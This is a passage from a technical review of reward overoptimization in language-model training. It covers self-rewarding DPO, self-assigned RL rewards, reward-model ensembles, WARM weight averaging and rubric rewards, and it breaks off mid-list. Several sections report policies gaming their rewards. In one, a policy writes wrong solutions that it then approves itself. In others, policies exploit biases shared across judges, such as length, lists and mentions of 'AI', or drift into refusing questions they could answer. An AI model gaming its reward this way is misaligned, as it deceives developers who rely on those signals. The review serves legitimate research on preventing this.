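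A self-trained judge can improve, at least for a few rounds. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), an 11-billion-parameter judge of images and text gained about 10% in the first of four rounds and about 3% in each later one. But in the self-rewarding experiments by Wang, Wang and colleagues, results improved significantly when a specialized 13-billion-parameter judge replaced the policy as its own judge. A 6-billion-parameter judge did about as well as the policy, which suggests that the quality of the judge limited the gains.

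Performance can also plateau when the labels have no clear fault. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model to rewrite formal proofs and found that its three measures peaked in the second or third round, then levelled off or declined. The researchers call this saturation, since the model had already learned the most common and useful rewrites. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a model that describes another model's internal activations gained less from each successive round of DPO, over at most six rounds, while its text became more repetitive. The researchers chose a checkpoint by validation performance instead of keeping the last one.

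A drop in one round is weak evidence that a model's performance has peaked. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) averaged results over three training runs of several methods. One method scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 in the second round but recovered in the third. Another fell from 52.4% to 50.8% on Arena-Hard in the third and final round.

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) reports that ordinary iterative DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7% in the second round, then fell to 23.4% in the third. When each round's reference policy, which DPO keeps the trained policy close to, was a merge of earlier policies, the win rate rose to 38.8% in the third round. Changing the reference policy prevented the drop, which suggests that the labels were not the whole problem.

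### The longest self-labelled run

The longest public run of self-labelled DPO on a general language model appears to be the five rounds after initial fine-tuning in *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024). The policy was a Llama 3 model with about 7 billion parameters. The gold measure was average accuracy on five benchmarks with answer keys, which were independent of the labeller. The training prompts included questions from those benchmarks' training sets, but not the answers.

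A policy this small is a poor judge when prompted to grade, so the researchers used its implicit DPO reward instead:

$$r_t(x,y) = \log\pi_t(y\mid x) - \log\pi_0(y\mid x).$$

With this method, the model labels an answer as best if earlier training raised its probability the most. If the first round favours a bad habit, the second round's labels are likely to favour it too.

The researchers' remedy checks whether the current policy and its predecessor rank the same answers alike. They turn Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, into a consistency rate $C = (1+\tau)/2$, and train on

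$$C\,\mathcal{L}(y^+,y^-) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}(y^-,y^+).$$

The second term trains on the same pair with its label reversed. The combined loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference for $y^+$ equals $C$, so an unreliable label can't push the policy towards certainty.

| DPO rounds | Plain self-rewarding | With the consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
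| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

The plain run peaked after one round and then lost more than 12 points. This is very probably overoptimization in the strict sense, although the published results don't show how the self-assigned reward changed. The labels were also unreliable. The consistency rate between successive policies was 0.39 in the first comparison and 0.46 in the second, below the 0.5 that unrelated rankings would average. Another measure of rank agreement in the same runs was positive, so the rankings were probably not as contradictory as these rates suggest.

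The run with the consistency term is good evidence for the weak form of the optimistic claim. The experiment passes the first three of the four tests because it uses an independent gold measure, continues well past the unprotected run's peak and includes that run for comparison. Slower training alone can't explain the result, because the protected run reached a higher peak. Cutting the weight on the ordinary DPO loss to a quarter gave only 81.3% after two rounds. But the protected run still fell about a point from its peak, and the policy was much smaller than a frontier model.

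Progress was not steady with an outside labeller either. When Wang, He and colleagues used a specialized reward model and the benchmarks' training labels to choose the pairs, the same policy reached 83.1% after one round and fell to 82.1% after the second.

Some narrower systems have run for longer. *POET* (2025) trained a model to rewrite prompts for image generators. With GPT-4o as the judge, every measure improved for six rounds. After that, image quality and aesthetics declined while the match between text and image kept improving. The first six rounds had used the whole dataset once, so the researchers suspect that reusing it caused overfitting.

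| Study | Policy | Length | Gold measure | Run without the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 70 billion | Two DPO rounds | GPT-4, the researchers and answer keys | None with a fixed judge |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | 8 billion | Four DPO rounds | GPT-4 | Gains slow without judge training |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 3 to 70 billion | Two rounds, against four without the remedy | GPT-4o | Still rising on AlpacaEval 2 at 8 billion |
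| Wang, He and colleagues | About 7 billion | Five DPO rounds | Answer keys | Falls from 81.0% to 68.6% |

None of these policies had more than 70 billion parameters, and larger models such as Kimi K2 have used self-critique only alongside other rewards.

### Self-assigned rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can update the policy and its self-assigned reward far more often than a few rounds of DPO do. The method in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) samples several solutions to a problem and rewards those that reach the most common answer. This works as long as the most common answer is usually right. If 40% of the solutions reach one wrong answer and 35% reach the correct one, training favours the wrong one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a reward of this kind drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards one, whether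 or not that answer is correct. The average reward then approaches its maximum, and the labels no longer distinguish between solutions.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) compared policies before and after such collapses. Scores on four mathematics benchmarks fell substantially, whether the reward was majority agreement or one of two measures of the policy's confidence. Scores on coding and general knowledge also fell with the confidence rewards, but hardly changed with majority agreement. Researchers still disagree about when training without outside labels works, as *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) acknowledges.

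*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows overoptimization most directly, because it tracks both reward and accuracy. The policy's reward came from its own answers to questions about its solutions. The researchers deliberately kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, and eventually accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write wrong solutions that it would then approve. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

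*StraTA* (2026) also combined self-judgement with outside information. It rewarded an agent mainly for completing its tasks and added a small reward based on the agent's judgements of its own steps. Over 50 training steps, the accuracy of those judgements rose from 72.6% to 90.1%, with GPT-5.5 as the independent judge.

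## Combining the scores of several reward models

When a policy grades its own answers, training can exploit the errors of that single grader. An ensemble of reward models defends against this if the models make different errors, because an answer that exploits a flaw in one should score poorly with the others.

### Three combination rules

Let $r_1,\dots,r_k$ be the scores that $k$ reward models give the same answer. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

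- The mean is $\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$.
- The minimum is $\min_i r_i$.
- The penalized mean is $\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2$, which subtracts the variance of the scores, weighted by $\lambda$.

The minimum and the penalized mean are conservative rules because they give an answer a lower combined score when the models' scores for it differ. The example below uses five reward models, $\lambda = 0.5$ and four possible answers to one prompt. Training favours the answer with the highest combined score.

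| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 0 | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.7 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 0 | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Excellent, underrated by one model | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.3 |

When only one model overrates a bad answer, both conservative rules still rank it below the sound one. The mean ranks it higher, because a single score of 6 raises the average enough. No rule corrects the ranking when all five models overrate the bad answer. The models nearly agree on that answer, so the penalty lowers its score by only 0.01 points.

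The last row shows that caution can lead to a worse choice. The minimum ranks an excellent answer below a sound one because one model scores the excellent answer too low, while the other two rules still rank the excellent answer higher.

Taking the minimum score also works only if the models share a zero point. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't supply one, because it depends only on differences between scores. If one of five models scores every answer to a prompt five points lower than the others do, the minimum is probably that model's score, and the other four have no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

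### The most favourable result

Coste and colleagues repeated the Gao team's experiment with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the preference labels and the gold score. The researchers also ran a version with a random 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same comparisons, that differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

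The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy. Overoptimization was hard to see in that range with clean labels, so the runs with noisy labels are the better test. In those runs, the gold score peaked and then fell with a single reward model and with the mean of five, but not with either conservative rule. The mean and both conservative rules all ended with a higher gold score than the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

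Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced but did not eliminate the decline in gold score. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, twenty times as large, which made the final gold score much lower.

The penalized mean worked partly because it discouraged the policy from moving towards answers that some of the reward models overrated, which the plain mean allowed. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO on their plain mean, but only by about 20% on the penalized mean.

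With an ensemble, developers also don't have to guess which reward model is safe. Among the five single models in the best-of-n runs, the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did, so held-out loss would not have identified the robust model.

In one set of PPO runs extended to 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and a KL coefficient of 0.01, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best. Apart from the size of the policy, this is close to what the strong form of the optimistic view requires. But a KL penalty can stop a policy from changing, so the extra steps may have added little optimization pressure.

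The simulated labels may also have made ensembles look better than real labels would, because flipping labels at random reproduces the errors of careless raters but not those of raters who all overvalue the same thing.

### Real preferences and shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used preferences from real people and got less favourable results. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned every copy five times to make reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members, like those in the earlier experiment, differed only in fine-tuning.

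The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model for summaries and PaLM-2-XXS for dialogue. Google has not disclosed the size of PaLM-2-XXS. Reinforcement learning ran for 20,000 steps. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preferences, supplied the main gold score.

The 3-billion-parameter reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet they often disagreed about which of 16 summaries was best. Two models with the same pretraining seed picked the same summary 57% of the time, and two with different pretraining seeds did so 40% of the time. Differences from pretraining therefore affected how the reward models scored new answers, and training on the preference data did not correct them.

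Ensembles with more varied members also worked better. When the researchers picked the best of 64 summaries by mean score, the summaries chosen by the ensemble with different pretraining seeds beat the starting policy's 90% of the time. Those chosen by the ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds won 87.3% of the time, and those chosen by a single model won 85.3% of the time on average.

Under reinforcement learning, however, better ensembles did not always prevent a decline. The table gives gold scores for the dialogue policy trained against the mean score of the smallest reward models. A lower KL coefficient lets the policy move further from its starting point.

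| KL coefficient | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The ensemble with different pretraining seeds reached a higher peak gold score with a weaker penalty, but its gold score then fell too. This result supports the weaker form of the optimistic claim, that ensembles reduce overoptimization without eliminating it.

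Ensembles of the 3-billion-parameter reward models looked less prone to overoptimization. As the penalty was reduced to the weakest level tested, the gold score rose from 2.55 to 2.65 with an ensemble that used different pretraining seeds, but fell from 2.32 to 2.25 with a single model. However, the gold model had been trained on the same preferences as the ensemble. Evaluation with a prompted PaLM 2 model, which had not been trained on those preferences, showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as KL grew. Ensembles still beat single reward models by this measure, so the remaining dispute is whether they eliminate reward hacking.

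The researchers then looked for patterns that became more common during training and that every member of the ensemble rewarded. In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. The human labels don't readily explain this, because preferred and rejected answers were about equally likely to be lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. Summaries rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. In all these cases the ensemble was about as vulnerable to the problem as its individual members.

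### Why agreement can mislead

Disagreement within an ensemble shows how much a score depends on random choices in training, such as the seed, not how far the score is from the truth. The two are related close to the training data, because the labels correct all the models. Far from the data, the models extrapolate, and models with the same design and similar training tend to extrapolate alike.

Suppose quality rises with length up to 100 words and then falls, and the labelled answers all have between 20 and 100 words. Five reward models each fit a straight line, with slopes of 0.019, 0.0195, 0.020, 0.0205 and 0.021 points per word. They score a 500-word answer between 9.5 and 10.5, about five times as high as a 100-word answer. All five are wrong, but they agree so closely that the variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ takes off only 0.06 points. The penalty grows with the square of the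 length, but the penalized score still keeps rising up to 40,000 words.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training examples. Reinforcement learning can push a policy's answers into that region.

No cleverer rule for combining the scores can solve this in general. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a short proof. Write each score as true quality plus an error, $r_i = q + e_i$. For any function $h$ of the answer, the same scores also satisfy

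$$r_i = (q+h) + (e_i-h).$$

If all five reward models score an answer at 3, its true quality might be 3, or it might be 0 with every model overrating it by 3. The scores and the disagreement between models are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires information from outside the ensemble, such as an answer key, or an assumption about how the errors behave.

The same paper shows how shared errors limit averaging. If every model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between errors is $\rho$, the error of the mean has variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, where $n_{\text{eff}} = k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ is the same effective number of judges that Hossain and colleagues calculated. The expected variance among the scores is

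$$\sigma^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-\rho).$$

With five models and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, averaging leaves 60% of the error variance, and even an unlimited number of models would leave 50%. If the correlation rises to 0.9, 92% of the error variance remains, but the disagreement among the models shrinks to a fifth of its earlier level. A developer who watched only the disagreement would think the reward had become more reliable.

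For best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab prove that the ensemble overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, apart from a constant for each prompt. For normally distributed errors, $v$ is the variance of the mean's error. If the ensemble cuts $v$ to 60% of a single model's value, its bound at about 2,150 answers equals the single model's bound at 100. Sampling more answers therefore offsets the reduction in $v$, which fits the pattern of a peak that moves but doesn't disappear.

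Another test used five real judges to score 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing the solution with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems. Using the minimum score or a penalized mean gave 13 each, and the best single judge gave 9. No rule reliably beat the plain mean. Only 3% of the solutions, which a 360-million-parameter model wrote, were correct, so the test could not have detected a modest advantage.

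### Later variants and larger models

Five separate reward models take a lot of memory, so later researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, 2024) gave one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model three final layers and used the lowest of the three scores. They trained a policy of the same size for 15 passes of PPO and measured quality with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. With a single reward, the gold score rose and then fell, while the shared model did about as well as three separate ones. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles worked better against reward hacking when each member had its own small set of trainable add-on parameters than when it had only its own final layer.

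A test with larger reward models was less encouraging. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against five reward models of 8 billion parameters each. GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's answers against GPT-4o's. The policy's win rate peaked at 49.1% at step 640 with one reward model. It peaked at step 896 with every ensemble rule, reaching 47.0% for the mean, 50.3% for the minimum and 47.8% for the penalized mean.

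Slower training would also produce a later peak at about the same height, so this result shows little more than a delay. The ensembles were a baseline for the researchers' own method, which trains one reward model to output a range of scores. That method peaked at 54.7% at step 960.

The ensemble's members also disagreed about as much on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese or Japanese, none of which resembled their training data. A penalty based on disagreement can't steer a policy away from unfamiliar answers if the members don't disagree more about those answers.

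Models from different families should make less similar errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tested this with a 4-billion-parameter policy, using as the reward the average judgement of the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve was smoother than with self-evaluation alone, but the same late collapse occurred. The ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell, because the policy had learned stock patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

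Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show how an error that judges share can end up in the policy. They trained policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters for 120 steps to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Policies earned 1 point for an accepted answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a rejected answer. Judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the starting policy's answers often rejected correct ones about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The policies trained on these judges' verdicts refused most questions of this kind, including ones they had answered correctly before training.

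A majority vote of five equally strict judges did not help. After training on the vote, the two policies refused questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. When one of four judges compared rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The loss did not show in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate. The runs don't show quality rising and then falling, so they are evidence about shared errors, not about overoptimization in the strict sense.

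| Study | Policy | Length | Gold measure | Run with a single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Best of 12,500; 3,000 PPO steps, with some runs of 10,000 | 7-billion reward model that also labelled | Falls with noisy labels |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | 770 million, and one undisclosed | Best of 64; 20,000 steps | Larger T5 reward model and PaLM 2 | Falls under weak KL penalties |
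| Ahmed and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 15 passes of PPO | 6.7-billion reward model | Rises, then falls |
| Sun and colleagues | 3 billion | Past step 900 | GPT-4o-mini | Peaks at step 640 |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* | 4 billion | Far past the accuracy peak | Answer key | Collapses |
| Yue and Vance | 7 and 8 billion | 120 steps | Answer key and an audit by Claude | Same loss with one judge |

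Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and three of the four later tests used larger ones. But the largest policy of known size in a public test of combined scores appears to have 8 billion parameters, far below frontier size.

Some larger systems use several reward models or judges without combining them as an ensemble does. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes CGPO, a method that sorts prompts into groups such as dialogue, mathematics and safety and assigns a reward model to each group. Specialized models may make fewer mistakes, but dividing the work doesn't in itself provide a second opinion on any answer. Adding up rewards for different qualities, as OpenAI did for a GPT-4o update in 2025, doesn't provide one either.

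There is evidence about how frontier models judge, but not about what happens when a policy trains against several of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models made such similar errors that the panel was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges, and five of the nine were enough to reach 90% of that. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

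All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and that answer was wrong on 29 of the 319. Independent judges of similar accuracy would be wrong in about one of every 10,000 unanimous verdicts. Nobody had optimized these questions to fool the panel. A policy in training would probably make unanimous errors more common, because answers that every judge overrates earn the highest reward.

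## Averaging the weights of reward models

An ensemble has to run all of its reward models on every answer. *UMM-RM* reports that four reward models of 1.1 billion parameters took four times as long to score a batch of answers as one did. Weight averaging avoids this extra computation by merging the models' parameters, or weights, into a single reward model before the policy starts training. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method for reward models in *WARM* (2024), short for "weight averaged reward models".

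### From several reward models to one

WARM has three steps:

1. Start every reward model from the same pretrained language model, with the same final scoring layer.
2. Fine-tune $M$ copies on the same preference comparisons, each with slightly different settings.
3. Average the copies parameter by parameter, $\bar\phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \phi_i$.

The policy then trains against the merged model as it would against any other reward model. In the second step, the researchers varied the order of the examples, the learning rate and the dropout rate, which is the share of internal units that training switches off at random. They also tried starting the copies from different checkpoints of the earlier supervised training. The copies need to differ because averaging identical ones would change nothing. Averaging two checkpoints from one fine-tuning run helped less than averaging two separate runs.

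If the copies stay close together, averaging their parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging their scores. Near the average $\bar\phi$, each copy's score is approximately

$$r_{\phi_i}(x,y) \approx r_{\bar\phi}(x,y) + (\phi_i-\bar\phi)\cdot\nabla_\phi r_{\bar\phi}(x,y).$$

The differences $\phi_i-\bar\phi$ add up to zero, so the mean of the $M$ scores is approximately the merged model's score. WARM therefore approximates an ensemble that averages its members' scores, while running only one model.

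### Why the models need a common start

Averaging the weights of two good reward models can produce a bad one. Suppose an answer contains $u$ useful facts and $v$ errors, and a small reward model has two internal units. The first unit counts useful facts and has a weight of 2 in the score, while the second counts errors and has a weight of −1. Another reward model has the same two units in the opposite order. Both models give the answer a score of $2u-v$. But averaging their parameters produces two identical units, each computing $(u+v)/2$ with a weight of ½. The merged model's score is $(u+v)/2$, which rewards errors as much as facts.

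Shared pretraining makes this kind of mismatch unlikely, because fine-tuning changes the parameters too little to rearrange the units. The models then have a property called linear mode connectivity. For any mixing proportion $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the merged model is at least as accurate as the two models are on average:

$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1+\lambda\phi_2\big) \ge (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_1)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_2).$$

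Ramé and colleagues confirmed this for reward models that shared pretraining. Earlier research had found that it fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random values.

WARM can only merge reward models that share the same pretraining, but Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results from ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds. WARM also produces only one score, so developers can't penalize answers on which the models disagree.

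### Why averaging should weaken memorized errors

Human labellers make mistakes, and a reward model can learn to reproduce individual wrong labels by memorizing odd details of the answers. The WARM paper argues that averaging the weights of several reward models suppresses such details more than averaging their scores does.

Their argument uses a simplified reward model with two layers. The first layer either detects a pattern in the answer or doesn't, which we can write as $f=1$ or $f=0$. The second layer gives the pattern a weight $\omega$, which is 1 if the model detects it and 0 otherwise. The pattern's contribution to the score is $f\omega$. If a share $p$ of the models learn the pattern, then with many models

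$$\text{mean of scores: } \overline{f\omega}=p, \qquad \text{merged parameters: } \bar f\,\bar\omega=p^2.$$

In a network with $L$ layers, the second expression becomes $p^L$. The following example uses two layers.

| Pattern | Share of models that learn it | Contribution with averaged scores | Contribution with averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign of quality | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Odd detail that fits a wrong label | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
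| Subtle sign of quality | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Length, if labellers overvalue it | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Merging the weights cuts the odd detail's contribution to a tenth of what it would be with averaged scores. It also halves the contribution of the subtle sign of quality, which is a drawback. It does not change the contribution of a preference for length that every model has learned. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give summary length as their example of a bias that WARM would probably copy.

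The argument was tested by flipping 25% of the training labels and merging pairs of reward models by averaging their weights. The merged models reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than score averaging did, by up to about six percentage points. They were also usually more accurate on summaries from other policies, but by two points at most. The experiment supports the argument in the case of random mistakes, but like the ensemble tests with noisy labels, it doesn't cover biases that labellers share.

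### The summarization experiment

The main experiment trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-3 models had written the summaries in the preference data, and PaLM-L, a large Google language model, picked the better one in each pair. The reward models were PaLM-XXS, and the policies were the somewhat larger PaLM-XS. Google has not disclosed their sizes, but their names indicate that they are at the small end of the PaLM family.

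The researchers trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on summaries from a range of other policies. They averaged the weights of the best two, the best six, or all ten. For comparison, they trained policies against each of the two best single models and against the mean score of those two. They trained the policies with a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method than PPO, and a weak KL penalty. The main runs lasted more than 8,000 steps of 128 summaries each, for a total of over a million.

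Two models provided the gold measures. A separately pretrained PaLM-XS reward model gave each summary a "control reward", and PaLM-L compared summaries from different policies.

The control reward rose and then fell in the unprotected runs, so WARM had overoptimization to prevent. Merging more models raised the control reward late in training and postponed the fall. The paper describes this as "delaying the collapse", and its curves don't support a stronger claim. Merging all ten models instead of the best six delayed the decline further but didn't raise the peak. The researchers suspect the peak didn't rise because the four extra models were less accurate.

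At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, WARM produced a higher control reward than a single reward model, and merging more models raised it further. WARM therefore did more than slow the policy down, and stopping a single-model run early would not have had the same effect. The best KL penalty was also weaker with WARM, because the policy could move further from its starting point before quality fell.

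PaLM-L's comparisons support the same conclusion. After 3,500 steps, the policy trained on six merged reward models beat the starting policy 99.8% of the time and a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. No other policy in the experiment beat it, including later checkpoints from the same run, so by PaLM-L's judgement that run peaked well before training ended.

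The often quoted 79.4% win rate compares two chosen checkpoints, so it shows that WARM can produce a better policy but not that the policy stays good. It may also overstate the improvement, because PaLM-L both judged the summaries and labelled the training data, and the reward models could have learned its biases. A win rate of 99.8% over ordinary summaries would be less surprising if some of it came from those biases. No people rated the summaries. The researchers said that human preferences would have been ideal, but they chose a cheaper labeller that earlier work had found similar to people. The fall in both measures is probably real, since shared biases would tend to hide it.

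The comparison with ensembles is also limited. Two merged models beat the mean score of the same two models, which is a fair test. But to save computation, the researchers did not run an ensemble of six or ten. Their larger merges combined more models than the ensemble did, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from merging.

WARM helps more than its effect on accuracy would suggest. Merging two reward models raised accuracy on unfamiliar summaries by less than a percentage point, but the merged model worked noticeably better as the reward in a long training run.

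Best-of-n sampling was a less demanding test. With up to 1,000 summaries to choose from (a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats), six merged models chose summaries that beat randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time. But quality was still improving at 1,000, so this experiment provides little evidence about overoptimization.

### Gemma 3

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says the company used weight averaging to train Gemma 3, a released family of open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The rewards included "weight averaged reward models" trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and known answers to mathematics problems. The report calls the method an improved version of WARM but doesn't describe the improvements.

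It includes no curve of quality against optimization. It also does not report how many reward models were merged, how long reinforcement learning ran or how a run with a single reward model performed. Its controlled comparisons cover other choices, such as attention layer design, image resolution and the size of the teacher model.

The 27-billion-parameter version of the finished model scored 1338 in preliminary results from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, compared with 1220 for the Gemma 2 model of the same size. But Google DeepMind had also changed the pretraining data, the architecture and the method of learning from a larger teacher model. During reinforcement learning, it also used the related techniques BOND, which trains a policy to imitate its own best-of-n answers, and WARP, which averages the parameters of policies. The 118-point gain could have come from any of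 these.

Google DeepMind's decision to use WARM is still some evidence that it is useful, since the company had presumably compared it with alternatives internally. However, a merged reward model takes no more compute to run than a single one, so even a modest delay in overoptimization would justify using it.

### Later comparisons

Researchers outside Google have since used WARM, with less impressive results. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, merging the smaller reward models from successive rounds had little advantage over using the newest one. The benefits of refreshing and merging may overlap, since merging a reward model that has already learned from fresh comparisons with older ones brings back some of their mistakes. The experiment also differed from ordinary WARM, which merges copies trained on the same data.

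Hahm and colleagues tested WARM on their 7-billion-parameter policy, built so that its better answers tended to mention "AI". They compared it with two other methods for making reward models more robust. InfoRM is designed to filter irrelevant information out of the reward model's internal representation, and RRM adds training examples meant to separate real quality from accidental features. The table gives the results of PPO. GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with the starting policy's.

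| Reward model | Highest share of answers mentioning "AI" | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Above 90% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |

The bias grew fastest under WARM and reached the same level as with an ordinary reward model. The two-layer argument predicts this. The link between "AI" and better answers was common in the preference data, so every copy could learn it, and averaging doesn't weaken a pattern that all the copies share. GPT-4.1 also rated the answers produced under WARM as by far the best. InfoRM and RRM limited both the bias and the improvement.

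WARM has also become a baseline for newer methods. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) merges six reward models for its WARM baseline, as the original paper recommends. *UMM-RM* merges only three, trained with different learning rates, so its comparison may understate WARM's performance.

### Merging parts of a single reward model

*UMM-RM* proposes its own form of merging, based on a mixture of experts. A mixture-of-experts model has several versions of some of its layers, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The method copies the relevant layers of one language model into eight experts. One is always active, and the model chooses among the other seven. After training on preference comparisons, the researchers merge the experts in each layer:

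$$\Theta = \alpha\,\Theta_0 + \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e\,\Theta_e, \qquad \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e = 1-\alpha.$$

Here $\Theta_0$ stands for the parameters of the expert that is always active, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.75. The researchers fit the other weights $g_e$ on 1,000 comparisons. All the experts start as copies of the same layers, which gives them the common starting point required for merging. Training takes about twice as long as for a single reward model, but the merged model runs just as fast.

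The main test used PPO to train a 1.1-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 steps. The gold score came from a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same preferences. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. The merged model generally achieved higher gold scores than WARM or an ensemble of four when its training had used four or six of the seven optional experts per token. Its gold score still declined after peaking, but stayed well above the ordinary reward model's.

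Merging the experts by averaging their weights made scoring faster, but it didn't consistently make the reward harder to exploit than leaving them unmerged. With six optional experts active, the gold score with the merged model reached a higher peak and then declined, while with the unmerged model it generally kept rising throughout training. With four active, the gold score with the merged model improved sooner and then held fairly steady.

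The balance between experts, set by $\alpha$, also affected the results. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.75 produced the highest peak gold score, but 0.5 produced the highest gold score at the end of training. At 0.1, the proxy reward climbed late in training while the gold score fell. A developer who looked only at the best checkpoint would choose 0.75, but 0.5 might work better for a longer run.

| Study | Policy | Length | Gold measure | Run with a single reward model |
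|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramé and colleagues | PaLM-XS, size undisclosed | More than 8,000 steps | Separate reward model and PaLM-L | Falls earlier than with WARM |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma 3 | 1 to 27 billion | Undisclosed | Public votes and benchmarks | None |
| Hahm and colleagues | 7 billion | PPO until the bias reached 100% under WARM | GPT-4.1 | Bias also reaches nearly 100% |
| *UMM-RM* | 1.1 billion | 3,000 PPO steps | 13-billion reward model | Rises, then collapses |

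## How rubric rewards work and the case for them

Even a merged reward model gives each answer a single number, so developers can't easily tell which qualities earned it. With a rubric, they can trace the reward to separate criteria, such as "names the correct diagnosis". The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes adding a rubric to an answer key to check the reasoning, which a right-or-wrong reward doesn't measure, and using a rubric for the whole reward when there is no key.

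### From a prompt to a reward

Turning a prompt into a rubric reward takes four steps:

1. A person or a language model writes criteria for the prompt, often with a good reference answer to hand.
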